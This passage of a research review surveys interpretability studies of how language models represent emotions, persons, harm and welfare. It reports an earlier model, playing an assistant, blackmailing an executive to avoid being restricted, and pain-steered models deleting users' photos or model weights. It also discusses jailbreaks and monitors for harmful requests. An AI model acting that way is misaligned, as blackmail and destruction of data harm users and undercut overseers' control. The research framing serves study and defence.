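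The vector for the human's fear while the human speaks was very similar to the vector for the assistant's fear while the assistant speaks. But vectors for the current speaker's emotions were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's emotions. The same division appeared when the researchers replaced the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2". So the model seems to have one set of emotion representations for whoever is speaking and another for whoever is not, rather than separate sets for humans and AI assistants.

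The two sets are arranged very similarly, with fear near anxiety and far from joy in each. A model could learn the same arrangement twice from the same kind of text, so the similarity does not prove that the two sets depend on a common representation. Of the four explanations, a scattered representation fits this result best, at least when an emotion is treated as one direction. A probe trained only on the present speaker's fear would largely miss the other speaker's fear. Removing one direction and measuring the effect on the other would help show how separately the model uses them.

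The vectors in the present-speaker set represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, rather than staying active for one character throughout. In sentences about a calm person and an angry one, the calm vector's activation rose again in later layers when the text referred back to the calm person. The same vectors therefore represent different people's emotions in turn, which is evidence of unity across individuals. A search for a permanent latent for each character's mood would miss this evidence.

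Representing an emotion is different from having it. A novelist, for example, can describe terror accurately while feeling calm. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person who has an emotion, and stress that these do not imply subjective experience.

Representing someone's distress is also different from caring about it. In one test, an earlier version of the model played an AI assistant that learned from company emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to restrict the assistant. The "desperate" vector rose sharply when the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. It was active again while the assistant reasoned about its own situation, before it blackmailed him over the affair. Adding the vector made blackmail more common, and subtracting it made it less common. The model had represented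 the man's desperation well enough to exploit it, so a unified concept of fear or suffering may be as useful for manipulation as for care.

### The same emotions in English and Chinese

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is unusual among SAE studies of emotion because it uses SAEs of more than one width. The researchers took 26 emotions and found up to ten associated words for each in English and in Chinese. They counted every latent that fired on any of these words as part of that language's "emotion space". They did this at three layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with a narrow and a wide SAE at each layer. The narrow SAEs had about 16,000 latents for Gemma and 32,000 for Llama. The wide ones had about 131,000 according to the methods description, but the results tables label the wide Gemma SAEs 32k.

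The table gives the share of all emotion latents that belonged to both languages, calculated from the counts that Wu and colleagues report. It also gives the accuracy of a classifier that used the latents to sort words into the 26 emotions, where guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Each cell lists the narrow SAE first and the wide one second.

| Model and layer | Latents common to both languages | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese |
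|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 9 | 54%, 24% | 68%, 52% | 68%, 69% |
| Gemma, layer 20 | 53%, 41% | 46%, 38% | 48%, 47% |
| Gemma, layer 31 | 26%, 14% | 39%, 34% | 35%, 27% |
| Llama, layer 7 | 54%, 30% | 60%, 48% | 74%, 72% |
| Llama, layer 15 | 41%, 25% | 66%, 61% | 75%, 73% |
| Llama, layer 23 | 26%, 16% | 50%, 43% | 66%, 65% |

The wide SAEs had more emotion latents in every case, but a smaller fraction of them were common to English and Chinese. English words for the same emotion also became harder to group, while the Chinese results changed less. At layer 9 of Gemma, a reader might conclude from the narrow SAE alone that emotion representations are mostly shared between the two languages, or from the wide one alone that they mostly aren't. The language model is the same, so this difference comes from the SAE.

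These counts are a crude measure of emotion. The English emotion space in the narrow SAE at layer 9 contains 8,249 latents, about half of the dictionary, so it must include many latents for spelling, grammar and other properties of the words. Some Chinese labels also differ in meaning from the English ones. The label for "disgust", 厌烦, is closer in meaning to "fed up", and the one for "entrapment", 陷阱, means "trap". A mismatch between the languages could therefore come from the translation.

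A prediction test gives better evidence of shared content. Wu and colleagues used latents to predict how people had rated the valence and arousal of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. The latents common to both languages did about as well as the full SAE dictionary, and latents outside both emotion spaces did significantly worse. A predictor trained on one language also worked in the other, though less accurately. Wu and colleagues report the same pattern across the SAEs they used. These results favour the view that the two languages share content, either as a common parent or as a manifold that many latents cover, but they don't show that the model uses this content.

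Steering the models by adding an emotion's latents made them write sentences that a separate classifier assigned to that emotion, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Steering Chinese answers with directions learned from English would test whether the directions transfer between languages, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it did this. It describes its Chinese examples as using English directions, but says elsewhere that the directions were specific to each language. The effects are less precise for subtler emotions. In one Chinese example, steering a prizewinning scientist's answer towards confusion produced a statement of overwhelming loneliness.

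### Disgust at rotten food and disgust at cruelty

Among emotions, disgust has the most support for fragmentation, but human usage may divide it too. English speakers call both rotten food and cruelty disgusting, although they would avoid eating the food and might want to punish the cruelty. Researchers dispute whether human emotions are natural kinds, so a model with two loosely related kinds of disgust might match human concepts better than a model with one.

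In people, disgust also overlaps with anger. Shu and colleagues point out that a text whose writer reported disgust may also describe some anger, so shared latents could reflect real mixtures of the two. They found that the models tend towards anger over disgust, which suggests an additional bias in the models. However, their experiments could not fully separate this bias from ambiguity in the labels.

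The transfer test could show whether the two kinds of disgust share a representation, if a researcher learned a direction from disgust at food alone and then removed it. If the model became less likely to call cruelty disgusting, without a similar drop for anger, the bodily and social latents would be parts of one concept. If only its answers about food changed, the model would have two separate concepts that English calls by the same word. The "disgusted" vector of a study like that of Sofroniew and colleagues cannot settle the question, because a vector built from stories about both kinds of disgust would respond to both whether or not they had a shared part.

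## People, from names to a general concept

Researchers have looked directly for concepts of disgust and fear, but hardly for a general concept of people. The closest case from work on SAEs is a latent for female words and names, where absorption is unusually easy to see.

### The hole at "Lily"

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents on a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her" and "girl", and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The SAE with 1,000 latents has a very similar latent, but it doesn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue" because each of those names now has its own latent.

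The researchers also trained a Matryoshka SAE, whose objective protects general latents, with 25,000 latents and the same average L0. It has separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a female-name latent without the holes. The language model is the same, so the holes come from how the ordinary SAE learns.

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the ordinary SAE obscures the fact that the model treats "Lily" as a female name. That is very likely true, but the latents alone don't prove it, since a Matryoshka SAE can have a general latent that the model never uses. One could test this by removing the female-words direction at "Lily" and checking whether the model still continues the story with "she".

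Absorption lowers an SAE's loss whatever model the activations come from, so holes similar to those in the four-layer model's SAEs should appear in SAEs for larger models, though at different widths. If names follow the same frequency rule as the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a name needs to make up about one token in a thousand to have an even chance of getting its own latent in an SAE with 1,000 latents. This is plausible in simple stories that reuse a few names, but hardly in ordinary text, where the holes would appear at much greater widths.

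The experiment was also small. According to an earlier post about it, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, and the results need checking on more realistic language models. Bussmann and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B, but there they measured absorption using features for the first letters of words, not features for people.

Even in the small model, the latent concerns gender rather than personhood. It leaves out boys and fires on "pink" and "doll". These stray words may be a sign of hedging, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds is more severe in narrower SAEs. The broad latent in the 300-latent SAE is therefore poor evidence of the model's concept "before" it split.

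### Famous people and familiar names

Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for many famous individuals. The SAE with 4 million latents has one each for Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. These latents fire on the person's name, descriptions of the person and the relevant history. The difference between a latent for an individual and one for a kind of person can be small. Under the researchers' rules, a latent for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely count as a latent for Feynman, but one for "physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not.

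The model uses at least one of these latents to find facts. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the five latents whose removal most affected the answer "Sacramento" were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Lakers. When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers latents still mattered most, but the California latent had little effect. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

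This example doesn't require the model to represent Bryant as a person, since a latent for a ship could help in the same way with a question about its home port. The researchers also tested a prompt about an unknown person, "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The two latents with the largest effect on the answer "sad" were for wanting to be alone and for sadness. Neither is specific to John or to people in general, though a latent for people could still have had a smaller effect.

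These findings are about names. The latents for individual people may well share general content. GPT-2's Einstein latent, for example, broke down into parts that included "famous people", but that category leaves out most people.

Another pair of latents responds to a much wider range of names, but they track familiarity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One latent fires on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and the other on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Strengthening the second made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the first led it to invent facts about a nonexistent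 player called Wilson Brown.

Neither latent represents personhood, because both work equally well for songs and cities. But they matter for testing a person concept, because a probe trained to tell famous people from ordinary objects may partly learn familiarity. It could then miss unfamiliar people even if the model represents them as people.

### Users as members of groups

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of the user, who is usually a stranger to the chatbot, in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained linear probes to read these attributes from the activations. The best probes were right 94–98% of the time.

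The researchers then pushed the activations towards one group or another while the model answered 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 matched the answers to the intended groups 93–100% of the time. In one case, the model at first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said no direct flights existed.

The probe accuracies are weaker evidence than they look. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on short sequences of text from the same conversations, without using the model's activations, and it was right 92–98% of the time because what the imaginary users wrote revealed who they were. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. The steering results don't depend on those accuracies, but they have a different weakness, since adding a direction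 associated with poverty could change travel advice even if the model doesn't normally keep track of a user's income.

A user's group is harder to detect when the user doesn't state it. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that probes on Gemma and Llama models beat simple guessing in some later layers, except for one attribute on one dataset. When users state their group at the start, models mostly retain it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) measured which group had the lowest surprisal under each model at the end of a conversation. It was the stated socioeconomic group at least 99% of the time in every model, but the stated gender only 69% of the time in Gemma.

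All these results concern demographic groups. A model could sort users by age and income without representing what makes them people, just as it could sort cars by age and price. Chen and colleagues also trained their probes to separate each group from the others, and anything that children and adults have in common would not have helped with that.

### Human and non-human characters

Language models can also speak as someone else. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play up to 275 roles, including consultants, hermits, ghosts and whales. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which these averages vary most.

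The first direction measures how much a character resembles the model's default assistant. Reviewers and consultants are at one end, and bards, hermits, ghosts and sea monsters are at the other, so it does not separate humans from non-humans. In two of the models, the second direction runs from collectives, such as swarms and hives, to individuals, such as teenagers. One of the smaller directions could still separate humans from non-humans. The researchers also subtracted the average over all roles before finding the directions, which removes whatever every character shares.

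Results from SAEs are similar. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the default assistant in Gemma 3 4B with four roles it can play (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories it writes. The four roles shared 34 of the selected latents at layer 9, but only 12 at layer 22. Latents for concepts such as "teacher", "robots" and "young child" increasingly distinguished the roles.

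One latent that makes the model's writing more immersive was active in at least 97.5% of samples for the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 45% for the teacher, whose style is closest to the assistant's. It therefore groups the janitor with the robot and the dog rather than with the other human. Danilov and colleagues discarded latents that were about equally active in all the settings, and these could have included one for any speaker or any person, so the result doesn't show that the model lacks a general person latent.

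Both studies concern roles that the model plays. A model might use similar representations to speak as a hermit and as a ghost, yet represent the two characters very differently when it reads about them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has separate emotion vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker, which is a reason to test playing a character separately from reading about one.

Personality traits come a little closer to a general concept of a person, because they apply to people of any group or profession. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares a model's directions for traits with personality impressions collected from the public. The two sets are arranged very similarly, and the model's two main axes match warmth and competence, which psychologists have long used to describe how people judge one another. A model with a general concept of a person would probably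 have a common scale like this for judging people. But people also call companies warm or competent, so the scale may not be specific to persons.

### Expecting a person, and representing a mind

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) comes closest to testing for a shared person concept. The researchers gave four open models pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a living agent, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a lifeless cause. They compared each model's average score for 400 to 450 nouns for people, such as "officer" and "farmer", with its average score for a similar number of nouns for things and events.

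In each model they found a *circuit*, a set of internal connections that reproduces at least 85% of the difference between the two sentences. The circuit contained 1.7% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7–13% in the other models. Removing just the 20 most important connections almost eliminated the effect.

The researchers then tested each circuit on new sentences, with names instead of common nouns, and with both changes at once. The table gives each circuit's share of correct preferences and, for comparison, the whole model's result on the hardest test.

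| Model | Circuit, new sentences | Circuit, names | Circuit, new sentences and names | Whole model, new sentences and names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95% | 69% | 5% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% | 94% |

Most circuits still worked after one change but not after both. When Punzo and colleagues searched for circuits that handle names, the new circuit and the old one shared 40–70% of their combined connections. They conclude that no single circuit handles animacy in every setting.

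This is some evidence against a single mechanism, but weaker evidence against a single representation. Different connections can read the same direction, so a circuit can fail to transfer even when the direction is shared. GPT-2's 5% is also below the 25% that random guessing would score on the original sentence pairs, where both preferences have to be right. A constant shift towards one kind of name may explain part of the failure.

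The nouns for living agents all referred to people, so the result bears on persons more directly than the studies of users and roles do. But because they included no animals, the test can't distinguish "person" from "living agent". It also measures whether the model predicts that a person will be mentioned next, not whether it recognizes one already described in the text.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, language models represent what someone believes separately from what is true, and these representations can affect the models' answers to questions about beliefs. The evidence on the mechanisms is limited, and the link between representing a belief and planning an action is brittle. Research on these representations concerns people in general, since anyone can have a false belief. But a concept of people limited to beings with beliefs would leave out newborn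 babies and perhaps patients in a coma.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

No study appears to have followed a general "person" concept through SAEs of different widths. Such a study would need to include people who lack the cues that make famous adults easy to identify. One could tell a model about a burning house and check whether it says that someone needs rescuing:

| Case | With a person | Without a person | Shortcut that this case would expose |
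|---|---|---|---|
| Famous person | Marie Curie is upstairs | The *Mona Lisa* is upstairs | Any famous name counts as a person |
| Stranger | Wilson Brown is upstairs | A painting called *Grey Harbour* is upstairs | Only familiar names count |
| Child | The baby is upstairs | The doll is upstairs | Only adults with names or jobs count |
| Group | The guests are upstairs | The paintings are upstairs | Only single individuals count |
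| No name or word for a person | Upstairs, the coughing hasn't stopped | Upstairs, the alarm hasn't stopped | Only words for people count |

A researcher could learn a person direction from the first two rows and then test it on the other three, by detection and by removal. Dogs, robots and ghosts belong in a separate set, because they test where the concept ends rather than whether it is unified. Recording whether the model writes "who" or "which" would also help. If removing the direction changes only this choice, the direction may handle only grammar.

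The test also needs a check on wording. Garg measures how much a probe adds to what the text gives away:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score of a classifier that uses only the wording, and the ceiling is the best possible score. If a person probe scores 96% and the ceiling is 100%, a floor of 90% gives $U = 0.6$, but a floor of 95% gives only 0.2. Testing on cases left out of training helps lower the floor. In Garg's study, probes that had learned to detect true statements from comparisons of numbers scored 97% on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 49%.

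The researcher would then measure how much of the person direction each latent adds, in several SAEs at each width, to study fragmentation. Suppose the direction has strength 1 in the model's activation when it processes the text about the baby. In a narrow SAE, a general latent might add 0.8 of it and other latents 0.1. In a wide SAE, the general latent might be inactive while a latent for babies adds 0.6 and one for families adds 0.3. The total is 0.9 in both SAEs, so the person content is still there but has moved to other latents. The researcher would then remove the direction from the model to test whether the model uses the same content for babies as for named adults.

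## Harm and welfare

Studies of "harm" in language models measure several different things: whether a request is harmful, whether the model tends to refuse it, whether an act is morally wrong because it hurts someone, and how well someone's life goes, which philosophers call welfare. These can vary separately. For example, a model can recognize that a request is harmful and answer it anyway, or refuse one that it recognizes as harmless.

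| User's message | Harmful request | Refusal | Moral wrong | Someone worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for help defrauding a pensioner | Yes | Likely | Yes | Yes, if the fraud works |
| Asks how to kill a frozen computer process | No | Sometimes, by mistake | No | No |
| Asks for a summary of a news story about a carer who withheld medicine | No | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions that their mother is losing her memory | No | Unlikely | No | Yes |

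A perfect detector of harmful requests would be silent on the last two messages, although both are about someone whose life is going badly.

### Harmful requests and refusals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases where a chat model's decision to refuse doesn't match the harmfulness of the instruction. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting that follows the instruction. They then checked whether the activations for harmful instructions that the model had accepted were more similar to those for other harmful instructions or to those for other accepted ones. At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by harmfulness, while at the end of the prompt they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

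Zhao and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions as a harmfulness direction. Adding either this direction or a refusal direction can make a model refuse, so they needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They added a question to each prompt asking whether the instruction could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

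The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, because a direction that only promoted refusal would favour "No". The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because "No" is also a common way to refuse and the direction could produce it regardless of the model's judgement.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions may vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. Anyone who uses refusals to measure a model's concept of harm may therefore overestimate how unified that concept is.

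*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. English and several Indian languages shared a representation of harm, which was nearly at right angles to the change in activation that accompanied refusal (cosine similarity of at most 0.10). The harm signal was fairly weak, though, since harmful and harmless prompts differed on average by slightly less than one standard deviation even in the best layer.

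### Detecting harmful intent with probes and latents

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE latents with ordinary probes as detectors of harmful intent. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and another 3,850 of kinds not in the training set.

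The prompts were hard to classify from their vocabulary. Some harmful requests included a *jailbreak*, wording meant to get a model to answer something it would normally refuse. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful text but asked only how many words it had. The new data came from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as finding synonyms.

The table gives the ordinary linear probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. It also shows how much performance fell when the researchers trained the probe on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations.

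| | Training data | Validation data | New kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the linear probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop with the original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop with an SAE trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the drop was about 27 times as large on new data as on validation data. Someone who tested only on familiar prompts would conclude that the SAE had kept nearly everything relevant to harmful intent.

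Probes with a single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on the validation data, but did clearly worse on the new kinds of data. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues likewise found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that adding SAE probes to ordinary ones did not consistently improve results.

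Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe combines many other concepts. Alternatively, the model may have the concept, but the SAE may capture it poorly or lack some of its components. "Harmful intent" may also be a vague category that depends on the labellers' values, although Smith and colleagues note that the linear probe's success on new data would then be surprising.

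Gibson argues for a version of the second explanation. A judgement about the overall tone or purpose of a text may be a continuous summary that the model computes by averaging over many tokens. An SAE can represent such a summary more sparsely by dividing the texts into smaller and smaller clusters, which eventually reflect the dataset rather than the model. This would explain why the latents did well on familiar prompts and worse on new ones.

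The linear probe's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model handles each kind of harmful request in isolation. But the study tested only detection, and a probe can detect something that the model never uses. The researchers also used an SAE to clean the data before comparing the methods. They noticed that a question-mark latent separated the two classes well, because only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they removed such differences.

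### Harm as a moral category

A model could detect harmful requests without connecting them to its broader representation of right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this connection in OLMo-3 7B, an open model from Ai2. The study built a three-dimensional moral subspace from stories, fables and ethical scenarios, then swapped increasingly large parts of it between the requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Moral judgements kept changing as the swapped part grew, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction achieved. About three-quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside the moral subspace. In a Llama model, however, refusal did depend on broader moral content.

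Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied moral concern about harm separately from refusal. They used moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Care covers compassion and its opposite, cruelty. For each foundation, they collected about 200 short scenarios, averaged the activations, and subtracted the average for either other foundations or breaches of social convention.

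They tested these vectors in 14 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, using Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven models without assistant training, the vectors separated posts about each of the five foundations from posts about social conventions. The separation was modest even at the best layer for each model and foundation: the median AUC was 0.61 for authority, the clearest foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty, the least clear. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports a similar result for human moral categories in general. Care and harm were the easiest to recover with a linear probe, but even their best $R^2$ was only 0.34.

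SAEs were available for four of the models. At each layer, Yu and colleagues took the ten latents whose decoder directions were most similar to each foundation's vector, and read the web pages that activated them most strongly. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, some care latents responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Qwen2.5 7B had one care latent for bullying and coercion and another for empathy and compassion. The researchers conclude that models build care from finer components, but they did not vary the width of the SAEs, so the finding doesn't show that a general care latent had split.

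Steering with the vectors changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values. The effect was close to linear in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, and one of the two exceptions was care in a Qwen model. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, each unit of steering raised the care score by about 0.24 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.04 for authority.

The researchers also steered with the sum of each foundation's ten latents, and this had a larger effect than the ordinary vector in 17 of 20 cases. That seems to favour the latents, but they are not independent of the vector, because the researchers chose them for their similarity to it. If ten latents each have a similarity of only 0.3 to the care vector and nothing else in common, their sum has a similarity of

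$$\frac{10 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{(10 \times 0.3)^2 + 10\,(1 - 0.3^2)}} \approx 0.71$$

Steering with the sum therefore partly repeats the experiment with the vector. It also lowered the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test by up to 3.5 points in the main range of steering strengths, compared with 0.6 for the vector. Neither experiment tested whether steering with the physical-suffering latents alone changes how a model judges emotional cruelty. That test would be more informative about a shared concept of harm.

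### From descriptions of values to decisions

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, ran an experiment closer to a transfer test. They had GPT-4o write abstract descriptions of ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, and trained linear probes on these descriptions in six open models. They then applied the probes to stories that illustrated a value without necessarily naming it, and to reasoning about concrete decisions. For example, the curiosity probe should respond to a story about children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it.

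In all six models, probes scored higher on texts about their own value than on texts about the other values, across descriptions, stories and decisions. Adding a probe's direction changed how the models judged concrete events and which action they chose, but not how they interpreted the abstract descriptions. The researchers suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. A simpler possibility is that an abstract description of curiosity is so plainly about curiosity that steering may have little room to change the answer. For the concrete events, the researchers had excluded cases in which the model was already nearly certain.

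These results support representations that work at different levels of abstraction, but they cover only part of the transfer test. The researchers added directions but did not remove any, so they did not show that the models normally rely on these directions. The ten values also do not include harm or welfare, though satiety and rest are close to parts of welfare. One could adapt the method by training a probe on abstract descriptions of harm, then testing it on accounts of a beating, an embezzled pension and a malicious rumour.

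### Why harm divides

A beating, an embezzled pension and a malicious rumour have different victims, evidence and remedies, so a good concept of harm should distinguish them. Separate latents for physical, financial and social injury could simply mean that the model has learned these distinctions. Whether it also has a unified concept of harm depends on whether the representations of these injuries have something in common.

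In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B for 55 kinds of harmful request, such as racial hate and employment scams. The probe directions seem to have a great deal in common, since in every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length. After the researchers removed each probe's direction, new probes could still detect the same kinds of harm accurately, so the original probe for each kind did not capture everything the model represented about it.

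The single direction may not represent harm, however. There were only ten prompts for each kind of harm, and all 55 probes used the same ten harmless prompts for comparison. Anything unusual about those ten would appear in every probe. Suppose each probe's direction is

$$w_k = c\,g + s_k$$

where $g$ is common to all 55 probes, $s_k$ is specific to one kind of harm, and all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. The share of the total squared length that lies along $g$ is then

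$$\frac{55c^2 + 1}{55\,(c^2 + 1)}$$

once one includes the small contribution of the specific parts to the main direction. This reaches 95% when $c$ is about 4.3. The common part has to be about four times as long as the specific part, but it could be harmfulness, the style of the ten harmless prompts, or a mixture. The probes' accuracy fell from 0.90 on similar prompts to 0.65 on other datasets, which suggests that style played some part.

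In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace used far more data, with 1,000 prompts for each of seven kinds of harm. They followed Olmo 3 7B through 39 stages of its training. The directions for violence, financial crime, drugs and non-violent crime were close together. Those for discrimination and hate speech were further away, and the one for privacy violations was the clearest outlier. The researchers conclude that the kinds of harm have a common component as well as lasting differences.

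Part of this arrangement was already present in the untrained model, so it must have come from the wording and structure of the prompts. Probes for several kinds of harm also scored almost perfectly on the untrained model, but they scored close to chance on test prompts that kept the same structure and replaced the harmful content. Most of the rearrangement happened early in training, and directions from later stages could change how often the finished model refused. So training seems to produce a usable representation of harm, but the similarities between categories are a poor measure of how unified it is.

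The evidence from these studies fits a hierarchy with a shared parent better than a fully scattered representation. Single latents in the DeepMind study probably failed largely because of the SAEs, since a linear probe found a direction that worked on new data. The differences between kinds of harm probably come partly from the model and partly from the breadth of the word "harm". For example, violating someone's privacy by reading their messages can wrong them without causing injury or distress.

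The categories used in these studies also affect the results. Most of the studies define harm by what a chatbot should not help with, and Shah and colleagues' list includes tax planning. We would not expect even a model with an excellent concept of injury to represent tax planning close to violence.

A clearer test would pair each harmful request with a matched harmless one, such as a request to commit a particular fraud and a request to report it. One could learn a direction from the physical and financial cases, remove it, and check whether the model still recognizes social harm.

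### Suffering and welfare

Few studies directly examine representations of welfare, and most of them concern pain. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, first examined SAEs for three models and found that latents labelled "pain and suffering" often represented something else. They then looked for a single direction for pain in 25 open models. They wrote 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and 100 control sentences about things such as fear, other negative emotions and painless sensations. They calculated the direction as the difference between the average activations for the two sets, after removing the main sources of variation among the controls.

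The direction separated pain from the controls in every model, with a median AUC of 0.98 on held-out sentences. It also responded less to injuries described as painless than to felt pain. This fits a direction for pain rather than welfare, because someone with a broken leg is worse off even under anaesthetic.

Those held-out sentences came from the same five kinds of pain, so the result doesn't rule out that the researchers averaged five separate representations. Word associations also explain part of the result. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors, which ignore context and word order, and still got an AUC of 0.85–0.88. By Garg's measure, with 0.88 as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the language models' median of 0.98 gives $U = 0.83$. The language models add a good deal to what word associations provide, but much less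 than one would infer from the 0.98 alone.

Tagliabue and colleagues found that the pain direction separated sentences about other people's pain from the controls, though it responded more weakly to them than to sentences about first-person pain. In longer conversations, it responded to harm aimed at the model but not to the user's suffering. The directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. A monitor for users' suffering that relied on the pain direction could therefore pass a test on single sentences but fail in longer conversations.

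When the pain direction was added, some Qwen 2.5 models, including fine-tuned versions, pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without steering. The researchers interpret this more as a disruption of the models' usual avoidance of harm than as an attempt to escape pain.

Asking a model about a pain state may not reveal it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that an injected pain state changed models' behaviour and remained detectable in their activations, but that models did not report the state more often than under matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

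Labels can also make welfare research look further along than it is. *Don't Ask* (2026) includes a "wellbeing" probe for eight models, which very clearly separated an assistant's answers in a sad tone from those in a happy tone. Because these answers were classed by tone, a cheerful message about a funeral would count as high wellbeing.

A test of welfare would have to separate how someone feels from how well their life goes. A child who gets a vaccination feels pain but benefits, while a pensioner who doesn't know that a thief has taken their savings feels fine but is worse off. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or goods such as health and friendship, and some cases would need different labels under different views. But the child and the pensioner would get the same labels under most views, so researchers could start with cases like these.

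Until someone runs such tests, results on harmful requests can't substitute for results on welfare. A harm direction that detects requests involving every kind of crime may not respond to loneliness or dementia. A model could also represent every loss in a person's life and still fail to detect that a request would cause one.

### A gap in a monitor and a gap in concern

If a developer monitors a chatbot with one latent for harmful requests, and the latent does not activate on 200 of 1,000 harmful requests, its recall is 80%. The consequences depend on why it missed those 200.

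If other latents have absorbed the harm content of the 200 requests, the model still represents them as harmful. It might refuse 95% of them (the numbers here are invented) and answer the other 10 without raising an alarm. A probe on the original activations could catch most of those 10. If the model doesn't represent the 200 requests as harmful, it might answer 90% of them, or 180. A better monitor would then help much less, because the activations contain little harm content to detect. The developer would need to change the model's training or use a monitor that doesn't depend on the model's concept of harm.

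To tell the two situations apart, the developer can look at how the model treats the missed requests and check whether a probe trained on other kinds of harm detects them. The absorption rate combines a probe with ablation for this purpose, but it requires labels people can agree on.

Even a monitor that missed nothing would show only that the model recognizes harm. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from Qwen2's own representation of harmfulness. On requests that used persuasion to get around the model's safeguards, the detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, which is why such a detector is useful. In those cases the model has the concept of harm, but the concept isn't properly connected to its behaviour.

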